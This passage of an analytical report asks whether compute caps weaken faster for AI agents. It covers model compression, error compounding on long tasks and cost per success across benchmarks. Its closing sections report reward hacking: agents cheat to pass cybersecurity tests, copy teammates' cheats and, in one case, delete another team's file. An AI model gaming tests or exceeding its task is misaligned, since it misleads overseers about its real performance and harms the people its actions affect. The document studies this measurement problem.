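| 8 bits | 31 GB | 9.3 ms | 62 billion |
| 4 bits | 15.5 GB | 4.6 ms | 62 billion |
| 16 bits, 2:4 pruning, zeros skipped | 31 GB plus a map of the zeros | about 9.3 ms | 31 billion |
| 8-billion-parameter student, 16 bits | 16 GB | 4.8 ms | 16 billion |

In practice, 4-bit storage savings are a little less than fourfold, because each group also needs its step size and sometimes other data. *Beyond Accuracy* (Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) measured a 3.4-fold reduction for its coding models.

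The last column stays the same across the three precisions because the chip usually expands each stored parameter to 16 bits before it multiplies. Quantisation therefore helps only under a cap on rated capacity, as the first section showed, whereas a distilled student gets more work out of either kind of cap. However, some methods, such as SmoothQuant, let the chip do its arithmetic on 8-bit whole numbers, which a cap that counted only floating-point operations could miss.

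### ACBench

Dong, Tang and colleagues (2025) built ACBench to measure how compression affects agent skills, and reported the results in *Can Compressed LLMs Truly Act?* They tested 15 open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters, including versions of Qwen2.5, InternLM2.5 and Mistral, and several small models that DeepSeek distilled from its reasoning model R1. They either quantised the models with GPTQ, AWQ and SmoothQuant or removed half of the parameters with magnitude pruning, Wanda or SparseGPT, without retraining them afterwards.

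ACBench has 12 tasks in four groups. The tool-use tasks separately score each step of handling a request, such as planning, choosing a tool and reading its output. In workflow generation, the model writes a plan for a job such as online shopping, and software compares it with a correct plan. The long-context tasks require finding facts in long documents or writing very long answers. The real-world group has 270 tasks in five simulated environments, including text adventures, planning puzzles, science experiments and software tools. These require many rounds of action, so they come closest to real agent work.

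The results below are for Qwen2.5-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters. The last column converts the published success rates into numbers of tasks.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Tool use (score of 100) | Workflow (score of 100) | Long-context maths (%) | Real-world tasks completed (of 270) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 70.0 | 44 | 61.3 | 30 |
| 4 bits, AWQ | 70.1 | 46 | 52.7 | 28 |
| 4 bits, GPTQ | 71.0 | 44 | 47.5 | 27 |
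| Half pruned, scattered (Wanda) | 62.3 | 46 | 35.0 | 13 |
| Half pruned, 2:4 pattern (Wanda) | 53.1 | 46 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Distilled from R1 | 43.6 | 20 | 0.0 | 0 |

Tool use and workflow generation do decline less than the other two groups. Dong and colleagues summarise the effect of 4-bit quantisation as a 1% to 3% drop in workflow and tool use and a 10% to 15% drop in real-world accuracy. For Qwen2.5-7B, the real-world drop is less clear than that summary suggests. The AWQ version completed 28 tasks and the original completed 30, a difference that could easily be chance, and the AWQ version got further in three of the five environments.

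Pruning did far more harm, mostly to the long tasks. The pruned model completed 13 real-world tasks instead of 30, while its score on the tool-use test fell by only 11%. Suppose a chip could skip every scattered zero, halving the operations per token, and the model wrote as many tokens per attempt as before. Compute per success would then rise by about 15% on the real-world tasks. On the tool-use test it would fall by 44%, if the score is treated as a success rate. Pruning would therefore raise compute per success on whole tasks even though it lowered it on separate steps, as the hypothesis predicts.

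The two groups that held up also resemble chat tasks, because the model either writes a plan without carrying it out or answers one step of a request without having to recover from its own earlier mistakes. The contrast with the other groups is therefore a rough comparison of chat with agent work, although a model that fails 240 of 270 tasks before compression is a poor proxy for a dangerous agent.

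Other results in ACBench don't fit a simple pattern. GPTQ cut the workflow score of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 from 69 to 36, but AWQ left it unchanged. On some long-document tests, compressed models did far better than the originals. After AWQ, InternLM2.5-7B went from 0 to 25 on questions about stories and from 50 to 99.5 on a retrieval task. Rounding a model's parameters is unlikely to improve it that much, so something probably went wrong in the uncompressed runs, and those tests can't support any claim about long context.

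The distilled model's collapse may have more to do with its training than with its size. Dong and colleagues suggest that R1 had little training in using tools, so its student couldn't learn that skill from it. They also suggest that a small model has to give up some abilities to gain others. The 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 43 on workflow, more than twice the 7-billion-parameter student's score, so size alone can't explain the result.

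ACBench also shows that a good choice under a memory limit can be a bad one under a cap on operations. At about the same memory use, a 32-billion-parameter model at 4 bits used tools better than a 7-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, but the larger model needs four to five times as many operations per token.

### Customer service and coding at 4 bits

The 2026 studies use newer models and record more of what the agents do. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight models from the Gemma and Qwen families on τ²-bench, in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and uses tools to solve their problem. All six did telecom support, and four also did retail. Each combination of model and task type had 456 runs at each of three precisions. At 4 bits, none of the ten success rates changed significantly.

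The agents' behaviour did change in some cases. In telecom, 19.5% of Gemma 4 31B's tool calls at 16 bits were to tools it didn't have, compared with 38.3% at 4 bits. Nearly all of these calls were to real tools on the customer's side, such as the airplane mode switch. The success rate still fell only from 66.7% to 65.4%, because τ²-bench allows ten failed calls before it ends a run, and the agent recovered from failures equally often at both precisions.

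Jang and colleagues then recalculated the success rates as if fewer failed calls were allowed. With a limit of five, the gap between the 16-bit and 4-bit models grew from 1.3 points to 7.5, and with a limit of two it reached 16.7. Someone breaking into a company's network can't count on getting away with ten mistakes, so the stricter limits are probably a better guide to dangerous work than the standard score.

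The extra mistakes also used more computation. The 4-bit agent took an average of 17.9 turns per run, compared with 16.4 at 16 bits. If each turn used the same number of tokens, the 4-bit agent needed about 12% more compute per success. Under a cap on operations, quantisation would therefore have slightly reduced the number of successes this agent could achieve.

But error rates rose significantly in only two of the ten combinations. Qwen 3.6 27B succeeded in 96.3% of telecom runs at 16 bits and 96.9% at 4 bits. Gemma's problem was easy to fix. When the software reminded the agent of its available tools after each failed call, the 4-bit version reached 71.3%, above the unaided 16-bit version. An attacker who noticed the problem could add the same reminders.

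Coding results are harder to interpret. Mehboob and colleagues gave four models 115 competition problems and let them run their code up to five times per problem. They found no statistically significant loss of accuracy at 4 bits, but the three Qwen models' scores fell in all six comparisons, by 7% to 23% of their original values. The largest Qwen model went from 13.9% to 10.7% under AWQ. If that drop is real, the model's compute per success rose by 30%, but it solved too few problems to distinguish a loss of that size from no loss. The fourth model, Devstral, improved slightly, probably by chance.

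Compression also changed how the models reached their answers. At 16 bits, the smallest Qwen solved 17 problems without running any code and 10 by running and revising its code. Under 4-bit AWQ, those numbers were 0 and 25. Final accuracy was almost the same, but the 4-bit model took more steps.

Better quantisation can avoid some of this waste. *SteerDistill* (2026) used a teacher model to guide the quantisation of Qwen3-8B. The resulting model completed more τ²-bench tasks than other quantised versions, with fewer tokens and tool calls per success. Those averages cover only the tasks each version completed, so they don't compare the versions on identical work. In sample cases, some of the agents asked for train tickets for a route the user had not specified, or removed a stock from a watchlist before the user had named one.

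It is unclear whether quantisation makes agents worse at recovering from a broken tool. In *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (2026), neither 8-bit nor 4-bit models had a consistent advantage across two model families and five prompts. Stricter scoring reversed one result, because some successes depended on software that repaired badly formatted output.

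### Where low precision stops working

Agents do break down at very low precision. Prejzner (2026), in *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, gave three small models 67 tasks in a simulated weather service, with instructions in Polish and tools documented in English. Many tasks needed a chain of tool calls, each using the result of the one before. Performance held up until roughly 3 bits and collapsed at 2. The best model fell from 48 completed tasks to 3, and another from 31 to 10.

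Engineers made the 7-billion-parameter Bielik-Minitron by pruning and distilling the 11-billion-parameter Bielik. The smaller model needs about 64% as many operations per token, and at 3 bits it completed about 65% as many tasks. If the two models generated similar numbers of tokens, the smaller one saved almost no compute per completed task. It also did worse when a tool returned a list in an unexpected order and the instructions were to take the first entry. In a separate test at 8 bits, Bielik passed all six tasks of this kind and the smaller model passed none.

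Prejzner tried to test whether quantisation damages agent skills before general quality, but he didn't measure general quality, so his results don't answer that question. His curves do show that agent performance doesn't decline early and steadily as precision falls.

Performance drops sharply between 3 and 2 bits, which limits how much quantisation can add to the erosion rate. A developer can go from 16 bits to 4 only once, and going from 4 bits to 3 would cut the data that a chip must read by at most another quarter. Once most operators use 4-bit parameters, this kind of quantisation can't contribute much to further yearly gains, for chat or for agents.

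### Compressing the stored context

Besides its parameters, a model keeps a KV cache in memory. For each token the model reads, the cache stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, so that the model can refer back to the token later without processing it again. A chatbot can usually discard its cache after a short conversation, but an agent needs its cache for as long as the job lasts. *AlignPred* (2026) presents a method for compressing the cache, motivated by agents that repeatedly return to the same instructions, documents and tool outputs.

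Storing the cache's numbers at 8 bits instead of 16 halves its memory but leaves the number of operations the same, and common serving software already supports this. Dropping or merging cache entries saves both memory and some operations, since the model has less history to compare with each new token.

Dropping and merging have given encouraging results for agents. *Practical Online KV Cache Compaction for LLM Agents* (2026) tested compacting the cache while agents worked. With a compaction ratio of 0.2, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B kept most of their accuracy. Peak cache memory fell by a factor of up to 3.5 for Qwen and 2.7 for Gemma, and the hardware served up to 4.2 times as much work with Qwen and 1.7 times as much with Gemma. Such gains weaken a cap on rated capacity, and they would be largest for agents with long histories.

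Even a small loss of accuracy could matter over a long run, though, because errors add up. *Benchmarking KV-Cache Optimizations across Task Quality and System Performance for Long-Context Serving* (2026) found that in most workloads some compressed cache was more accurate than the full one, but that the effect on accuracy depended strongly on the type of task. *AgentKV* (2026) tested agents that included some with notes in an external memory. For those agents, differences between compression methods were often too small to measure, because the notes held part of what the agent needed to remember. A good scaffold can therefore hide a model's weaker memory or make up for it.

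### Why broad skills might go first

Researchers have several explanations, some better tested than others, for why compression would harm breadth, rare knowledge and long-context coherence before other abilities.

Compressed models may lose rare knowledge first, because a model has to store all its knowledge in its parameters and compression removes what training reinforced least. Jang and colleagues cite earlier work in which compressed models lost most on rare and under-represented inputs and produced more made-up facts. Those studies tested single answers, so they support the claim for chat. An agent can often look up a missing fact, so lost knowledge may harm agents less than chatbots, unless the agent doesn't detect that the fact is missing.

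Jang and colleagues propose a more general mechanism. At each step a model gives every possible token a score. Rounding the parameters adds a small random error to each score, which can tip the choice to the wrong token when the correct token's score is only slightly above its closest rival's. Compression should then make a model repeat the mistakes it was already prone to, and this is what happened with Gemma. Of its 1,646 calls to unavailable tools at 4 bits, all but three named a tool that the 16-bit version had also wrongly called. The test is indirect, since the researchers had not recorded the scores. If the explanation is right, compression should most harm broad work in unfamiliar settings, where close scores are probably more common, but Jang and colleagues didn't test that prediction.

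A compressed model may lose track of its instructions as its context grows. Jang and colleagues tested this and found no support for it. The 4-bit agent made 1.3 to 2 times as many errors as the 16-bit one throughout the run, with no rise towards the end, and both made fewer errors when the context was longest. But a typical run had only about 16 turns. In ACBench, the quantised versions of InternLM2.5-7B found a fact in a document of up to 40,000 tokens about as well as the original, but the versions pruned with Wanda and SparseGPT did worse beyond about 20,000. Pruning therefore seems to hurt long-context memory more than quantisation does.

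Spare capacity is another possible explanation. Dong and colleagues found that the largest Qwen2.5 model kept its workflow skills when compressed to 4 bits, while the 3-billion-parameter one lost up to half of its performance on some tasks. They think larger models have redundant parameters that absorb the damage. But Mehboob and colleagues saw the biggest drop in their biggest model, and Jang and colleagues found that size didn't predict damage and that it mattered more whether the uncompressed model already tended to make the error. If so, a developer who first trains those errors away can compress the model safely, and the hypothesis would hold only for skills that nobody has yet made reliable.

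### The case for small models

Common practice is evidence against the idea that compression ruins agents. According to Jang and colleagues, companies that serve models at scale quantise the parameters by default, and Prejzner notes that people almost never run small open-weight models at full precision. Developers can also round the parameters during training, so that the model learns to work at low precision. Dong and colleagues left this method out, so ACBench may overstate how much performance a careful developer would lose to compression.

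In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), Peter Belcak and colleagues go further and argue that most steps of an agent's work don't need a large model, because most of its calls to a model are narrow and repetitive, such as filling in the fields of a tool call or summarising a file. They define a small model as one that runs on a consumer device at a useful speed, which in 2025 meant under about 10 billion parameters. Running a 7-billion-parameter model takes a tenth to a thirtieth of the FLOP, energy and response time of one with 70 to 175 billion.

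They consider the objection that a large model will always understand language better than a small one of the same generation. They answer that developers can fine-tune a small model for one job, and that a well-designed agent breaks complex problems into steps so simple that general understanding hardly matters. They accept a second objection, that a large model serving many customers may keep its chips busier than a specialised one can. For work that needs general reasoning, they recommend using a large model to direct the work and small ones for the routine steps.

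A mixture limits how much computation an agent can save. Let f be the share of tokens that the large model still has to handle, and suppose the small model needs a twentieth of the operations per token. The agent then needs

f + (1 − f) ÷ 20

of its original computation. If the large model handles a fifth of the tokens, the total is 0.24, or a fourfold saving. Even if the small model cost nothing, the saving could not exceed fivefold. A chat service that could switch entirely to the small model would save twentyfold. The small-models argument is therefore compatible with slower gains for agents, although a fourfold gain is still a large one for a regulator to deal with.

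Belcak and colleagues' method for replacing large models also needs data. They suggest recording an agent's calls, sorting them into recurring types, and fine-tuning a small model once there are 10,000 to 100,000 examples. Someone automating phishing could collect that many, but it would be much harder to do so for a rare kind of attack on an unfamiliar network. The large model would have to do the work many times before a small one could learn it.

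ACBench also appears to weaken part of their evidence. They cite DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as a small model that outperforms much larger commercial ones. In ACBench, that model did worse than the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B on tool use and completed none of the 270 real-world tasks, so a model can improve greatly on reasoning tests and still lose the ability to act.

### Muse Wonder and Muse Ember

Newer small models are much better agents. For example, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026), Meta's large Muse Wonder scores 44 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and costs $6.95 per task, while the small Muse Ember scores 36 and costs $0.14, about a fiftieth as much. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) presents Ember as a model for work that agents do all day, such as tool calls, coding subtasks and extracting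 information.

Artificial Analysis (2026) gives at least 45% of the index's weight to agent tasks, with 15% each for FrontierCode 2.0 (real coding jobs) and Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks in a terminal), 10% for Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 5% for AutomationBench-AA. The other parts include office work, hard science problems and tests of knowledge.

Ember matches Wonder on AutomationBench-AA, with 68.1%. This is the best evidence here that a much cheaper model can do some agent work just as well. But that test makes up only a twentieth of the index, and the eight-point gap between the models must come from the rest. Ember's main weakness is knowledge. It answers 21.1% of the questions on AA-Omniscience correctly, against 50.5% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, mostly because it declines to answer 64% of them. If Wonder did as well as Gemini, the difference in accuracy would explain about three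 of the eight points, and much of the gap would come from agent tasks, science or office work.

Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 also scores 36 overall, but its results on agent work differ from Ember's. Ember leads by 40.9% to 32.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 but trails by 27.2% to 34.9% on FrontierCode, which tests whether a project's maintainer would accept the agent's change. A regulator could therefore learn little about the models' agent skills from the overall score, including which is the more capable programmer.

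The fiftyfold difference doesn't measure how fast a cap weakens either, because Ember scores lower than Wonder and the costs are based on prices, not compute. Meta also charges 60% less for reused text than sellers of similarly priced models do, and reused text makes up most of the cost of the agent tests. For the comparison to be evidence about a cap, we would need the FLOP each model uses per completed task, measured separately for AutomationBench-AA, the coding tests and the exams.

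### A checklist for testing a compressed model

1. Write down the precision of the parameters, the arithmetic and the stored context, and the share of parameters removed. Report memory, data movement and FLOP separately, and count whole-number operations as well.
2. Compare the compressed model with its own uncompressed parent, using the same scaffold, prompts and time limits. Add a smaller model that needs the same FLOP per token, since a developer could use that instead.
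3. Give both versions chat tasks and long agent tasks in the same study. Prejzner's main question went unanswered because he measured only one side.
4. Choose tasks that the parent sometimes completes and sometimes fails. All of Mehboob and colleagues' models scored zero on the hardest problems, so those problems revealed nothing about compression.
5. Count every token in every attempt, failures included, and calculate compute per success. A compressed model that takes more turns can lose what it saved on each one.
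6. Sort failed tool calls by type, and recalculate success with a strict limit on errors. For dangerous tasks, choose the limit according to how many mistakes a real target would forgive.
7. Repeat each task several times, but treat the repeats as one task in the statistics. State the smallest loss that the study could have detected, because "no significant difference" can hide a loss of a fifth.
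8. Check the scoring with answers known to be right. In an early run, Prejzner's software rejected correct answers that differed only in rounding, which made the collapse seem to start a step earlier than it did.
9. Try to repair the compressed model with a better prompt, software that blocks invalid tool calls, or some extra training. An attacker would do the same, so the repaired model is the one that shows how far compression weakens the cap.

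## Measure reliability on long tasks

A compressed or smaller model may make only a few more mistakes than the model it replaces, but on a long job those few can cost it almost all of its successes. Suppose a task takes m steps, the agent gets each step right with probability q, and a single wrong step ruins the task. If the steps are independent, so that a mistake at one doesn't change the odds at any other, the share of attempts that succeed is

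s = q^m

The table compares a reliable model, which makes one fatal error in 1,000 steps, with a low-compute model, which makes five but uses a quarter of the compute per step. Both take the same number of steps.

| Steps in the task | Reliable model succeeds | Cheap model succeeds | Cheap model's compute per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 95% | 3.8 times lower |
| 200 | 82% | 37% | 1.8 times lower |
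| 1,000 | 37% | 0.7% | 14 times higher |

The cheap model loses its advantage at the length where its extra failures cancel its savings:

m = ln(a) ÷ ln(q₁ ÷ q₂)

Here a is the reliable model's compute per step divided by the low-compute model's, and q₁ and q₂ are their respective success rates per step. In this example, the limit m is about 345 steps. If engineers cut the low-compute model's compute per step by another factor of ten, the limit would rise only to about 920 steps, because it depends on the logarithm of a. If they instead cut that model's fatal errors from five in 1,000 steps to three, the limit would double to about 690 steps, even with no further reduction in compute per step.

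Compounding can therefore also make a cap weaken faster for agents. The same improvement, from five fatal errors to three per 1,000 steps, cuts the number of attempts the low-compute model needs to complete a 1,000-step task from 150 to 20. On a 10-step task, it cuts attempts by only 2%. So how quickly a cap weakens for long tasks depends mostly on how quickly low-compute models become reliable, and much less on how quickly their compute use falls.

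### Errors that an agent can undo

Few real mistakes are fatal. An agent that mistypes a command usually reads the error message and tries again. If it makes a mistake on a share u of its steps and recovers from a share r of those mistakes, then

q = 1 − u × (1 − r)

An agent that errs on 5% of its steps and recovers from 90% of those errors has a q of 0.995. If it recovered from 98% of them, q would be 0.999 at the same error rate. A study that counts only mistakes, or only final scores, can't separate the error rate from the recovery rate. Jang and colleagues could separate them for Gemma because they recorded each failed tool call and what the agent did next.

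Whether retries help depends on when the agent discovers the error and whether it can reverse it. The next table is for the same two models, assuming that checking uses no compute and is always right.

| What happens after an error | 200 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| The agent discovers it at the end and starts again | 1.8 times lower | 14 times higher |
| The agent discovers it at once but has to start again | 2.6 times lower | 4.3 times higher |
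| The agent checks every 50 steps and returns to the last good point | 3.3 times lower | 3.3 times lower |
| The agent discovers it at once and undoes that step | 4.0 times lower | 4.0 times lower |

The entries give the less reliable model's compute per success relative to the more reliable model's. With regular checks, this ratio no longer depends on the length of the task. Programming comes close to this case because tests can catch errors and version control can restore an earlier copy. An intruder who sets off an alarm can't undo it, so the first two rows describe intrusions better. The intruder could still prepare and test much of the operation offline, where mistakes waste only compute.

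Failures also tend to cluster in certain tasks. A model that averages five fatal errors per 1,000 steps would succeed on 0.7% of 1,000-step tasks if every task had the same error rate, but on 50% if all the errors fell in half of the tasks. In the second case, the benchmark would average two attempts per success, yet a task from the hard half would take about 23,000. Average compute per success on a benchmark is therefore a poor guide to any particular task unless the researcher also reports how the failures were spread.

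### Success on every attempt

Yao and colleagues (2024) introduced a measure of that spread in *τ-bench*, a customer-service test whose successor, τ²-bench, came up in the section on compressed models. They called it pass^k, the probability that an agent completes the same task on all of k separate attempts. If an agent has tried a task n times and succeeded c times, the estimate for that task is

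pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The researcher then averages over tasks. An agent that succeeds six times out of eight has a pass^4 of 15 ÷ 70, or 21%. The companion measure, pass@k, is the probability of at least one success in k attempts. Someone who can try freely and recognise a success needs only a high pass@k, whereas someone who gets a single chance each time, over many occasions, needs a high pass^k.

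In Yao and colleagues' test, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt. If every task had been equally hard, it would have completed a task eight times in a row only 2% of the time, but it did so a little under 25% of the time. Its failures were therefore concentrated in certain tasks, and more retries would have helped less than the single-attempt score suggests.

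Single-attempt scores on the successor have since become very high. *Amazon Steps Forward* reports 93% in telecom support for Amazon's previous flagship, Nova 2 Pro Preview, level with Grok 4.1 Fast and Kimi K2 Thinking. The small Qwen 3.6 27B reached 96% in Jang and colleagues' runs, so small models show no deficit on this measure, although the two sets of runs may have differed in their set-up. Two models that both score 93% on single attempts could still differ in consistency, because their pass^8 could be anywhere from 56%, if all tasks are equally hard, to 93%, if the model always fails the same ones.

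### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures how reliably models complete tasks of different lengths. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues estimate how long skilled people need for each task, have a model attempt all of them, and fit a curve to its success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The model's 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those success rates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model in the paper, had a 50% horizon of about an hour and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes.

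If errors struck at a constant rate per minute of work, the 50% horizon would be 3.1 times the 80% horizon (ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.8). A fourfold gap is somewhat wider, as one would expect if tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Under the constant-rate assumption, a time horizon also gives a success rate for any length of task t:

s = 2^(−t ÷ H)

where H is the 50% horizon. Suppose one model has a horizon of four hours, and another has a horizon of one hour and uses a tenth of the compute per attempt (both invented). The weaker model needs less compute per success on tasks of up to about 4.4 hours. On an eight-hour task it needs 6.4 times more.

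This makes published horizons useful for judging a cap, since nobody has to decide what counts as a step. But the weaker model may also take more turns on a long task, which would lower the crossover point. The formula is least reliable for tasks much longer than the horizon, where a model's success rate depends on a few lucky runs.

### Long simulated runs

Pass rates don't distinguish an agent that collapses after an hour from one that makes a slip at the end. Backlund and Petersson (2025) designed *Vending-Bench* to show collapse. The model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine business, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Its score is what the business is worth at the end. Each decision is easy, but a run can use more than 20 million tokens.

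In the original tests, every model broke down in some runs, including the models that usually made a profit. They misread delivery schedules, forgot orders, or got stuck in loops of irrelevant behaviour from which they seldom recovered. The breakdowns did not coincide with the model's context filling up, so a lack of memory doesn't seem to explain them. Jang and colleagues likewise found, on much shorter runs, that error rates did not rise as the context grew.

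To calculate compute per success from such a test, a researcher has to choose a threshold, such as doubling the starting money, and count the runs that reach it. Average profit is a poor substitute because one excellent run can offset several bankruptcies. For someone who needs an agent to run unattended, the share of runs that collapse usually matters more than the average profit.

### Scores on short and ultra-long tasks

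The most useful recent comparison of cheap and expensive models comes from Amazon's (2026) launch of its open-weight model Ergo on 1 December. Amazon ran 13 models on AI SWE and Ultra Long Horizon, two coding tests drawn from its own businesses, whose data it kept out of Ergo's training. The first four columns of numbers below are percentages from Amazon's tables, with one attempt per task on the three coding tests. AutomationBench-AA scores come from a public leaderboard.

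| Model | AutomationBench-AA | DeepSWE (public coding test) | AI SWE | Ultra Long Horizon | AI SWE rate to the power 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 76.4 | 75.2 | 78.7 | 72.6 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 71.3 | 85.3 | 60.1 | 57 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.5 | 71.2 | 80.8 | 44.9 | 47 |
| Ergo | 70.0 | 74.2 | 65.4 | 20.5 | 23 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 73.3 | 77.9 | 58.6 | 13.1 | 15 |
| GPT-5.5 | 47.3 | 69.2 | 55.3 | 7.3 | 13 |
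| Inkling 2 Small | 45.6 | 67.3 | 51.3 | 6.0 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.6 | 60.1 | 40.8 | 5.7 | 4 |

Ergo beats Opus 5.5 by three points on DeepSWE but trails it by 40 points on Ultra Long Horizon. Inkling 2 Small is within four points of Opus 5.5 on DeepSWE but completes a tenth as many Ultra Long Horizon tasks. Anyone who looked only at DeepSWE would conclude that cheap models had caught up with Opus 5.5.

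The last column tests the compounding formula. If an ultra-long task were like several AI SWE tasks in a row, a model's success rate on it would be its AI SWE rate raised to some power. With an exponent of 3.5, chosen to fit the data, the formula comes within six percentage points of the actual rate for 12 of the 13 models, although it can be wrong by a factor of two when scores are low. The weaker models' poor results on ultra-long tasks are therefore about what their results on shorter tasks predict, with little sign of a separate loss of coherence. The exception is Fable 5.2, which completes 73% of the ultra-long tasks, compared with the formula's prediction of 43%. This suggests that a developer can improve performance on long tasks without a matching improvement in AI SWE scores.

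The table also contains evidence against caps weakening more slowly for agents. Ergo's success rate is 1.07 times that of GPT-5.5, a closed model from the previous generation, on DeepSWE, 1.2 times on AI SWE and 2.8 times on Ultra Long Horizon. If an attempt with Ergo uses the same fraction of the compute of a GPT-5.5 attempt on all three, compute per success has fallen most on the longest tasks. In any given month, the expensive models are furthest ahead on long tasks, but the cheap models that follow may close the gap fastest there.

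### What a tenth of the cost buys

The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) relays Amazon's claim that Ergo did its coding tasks at a tenth of the cost of Opus 5.5. Amazon gives Ergo's average as $1.41 per task, so Opus 5.5 would have cost about $14.10. Dividing by the success rates gives

Ergo: $1.41 ÷ 0.654 = $2.16 per success

Opus 5.5: $14.10 ÷ 0.853 = $16.53 per success

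Accounting for failures reduces the tenfold saving to 7.7-fold. If the price ratio were the same on Ultra Long Horizon, the saving there would be 3.4-fold. The saving shrinks on longer tasks, as the hypothesis predicts, but Ergo would still be cheaper.

These averages hide the tasks that only Opus 5.5 solved. Its success rate is 20 points higher than Ergo's, so those tasks make up at least 20% of the test and could make up as much as 35%. The $2.16 average doesn't apply to them, because the price of a success there depends on whether Ergo would eventually succeed if it kept trying, which a single attempt per task can't show. If Ergo's failures were pure chance, retrying each failed task once would raise its success rate to 88%, above Opus 5.5's, at the same cost per success. If it always failed the same tasks, its success rate would stay at 65% no matter how many times it tried.

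A careful operator would use both models. If Ergo tries every task, a reliable test catches its failures, and Opus 5.5 takes over the 34.6% that Ergo fails, the average cost is $1.41 + 0.346 × $14.10, or $6.29 per task. If Opus 5.5 can do everything that Ergo can, the pair matches Opus 5.5's 85.3% success rate at $7.37 per success, which is 2.2 times cheaper than using Opus 5.5 alone. The saving is 7.7-fold if the operator accepts Ergo's lower success rate. The erosion rate defined earlier holds the result fixed, so the 2.2-fold saving is the relevant one.

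None of these figures is a compute ratio, because prices also reflect chips and margins. According to EconoTimes' *Amazon’s Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026), Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, so its low price isn't due to a small model size. However, only some of those parameters may be active for each token.

The price gap varies with the job. In *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents*, Bien ran one podcast transcript through his agent, which produces titles, a summary and checked web links, once with Ergo and once with Opus 5.5. Ergo cost between $0.21 and $0.35, depending on how Amazon bills stored text, and Opus 5.5 cost $1.04, so Ergo was three to five times cheaper. Ergo wrote 23% more output tokens and delivered 20 verified links to Opus 5.5's 32, which made it only about two to three times cheaper per verified link. This is a single run of each model, but it shows how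 a yes-or-no score can overstate a cheaper model's advantage by ignoring the quality of the result.

The Rundown AI advises companies to count the cost of human review as well as retries. Reviewers have to read the failures too, so if checking each result costs more than about $40, Opus 5.5 becomes the cheaper way to get an accepted result. Review costs matter less under a compute cap, since human reviewers use no FLOP. An operator with little compute but plenty of staff could have people check the results and keep most of the saving.

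### Passes that come from cheating

All of these calculations assume that a pass means the agent did the task. Agents sometimes pass by exploiting a flaw in the test, which researchers call reward hacking. The honest success rate is then lower than the recorded one, and

true compute per success = recorded compute per success ÷ (1 − g)

where g is the share of passes that the agent obtained by cheating.

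*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) measured that share by auditing 1,518 attempts by 22 models on 23 cybersecurity challenges. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. The true compute per success was therefore about 1.6 times what the pass rates implied, and cheating inflated some models' success rates as much as fivefold. Earlier audits had found cheating in a tiny share of logs on the same kind of test. If cheating inflated success fivefold for only the cheaper of two models, a 7.7-fold saving like Ergo's would shrink to 1.5-fold.

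The harshest instructions not to cheat cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed tasks by cheating, and four cheated more often than before. So researchers who only add a warning to the prompt still have to read the transcripts.

Cheating can also spread between agents, destroying the independence that retries rely on. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. A third of the agents cheated in the first round when they knew that passing the visible tests was enough. After seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated. Most copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A thousand attempts by agents that share their work may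 therefore amount to a few attempts repeated many times, and catching one bad result doesn't remove it from the agents' shared record.

An answer key helps an agent on a benchmark, but a real target has none, so the success rate without cheating is the better guide to danger, except when the task is to get around a check. Some behaviour that counts as cheating on a coding test would then be part of the skill.

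### Cheating rates and price

Cheating would bias the comparison between cheap and expensive models if the cheap ones cheat more. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The company repeated each scenario five times (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one example, an agent asked to free space in a shared store deleted a file that another team was using.

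| Model or group | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

If these rates applied to passes on an ordinary benchmark, Gemini 3.8 Flash's true compute per success would be 2.7 times its recorded figure, and GPT-6.2 Astra's would be almost unchanged. The rates can't be carried over directly, because the scenarios include temptations to cheat that other tasks may lack, and a run that involves cheating may still fail.

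Cheaper models appear to cheat more. The open-weight models, which tend to be cheap, all cheated at least four times as often as Anthropic's newest two, and a model from Google's low-cost Flash line had the worst result. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* found a related habit in the open-weight Kimi K3, which mentioned all three of the grader, a reference solution and the construction of the test in about 20% of its runs. Claude and GPT models did so in at most 2%. Mentioning the grader isn't cheating, but it is a sign of attention to the score.

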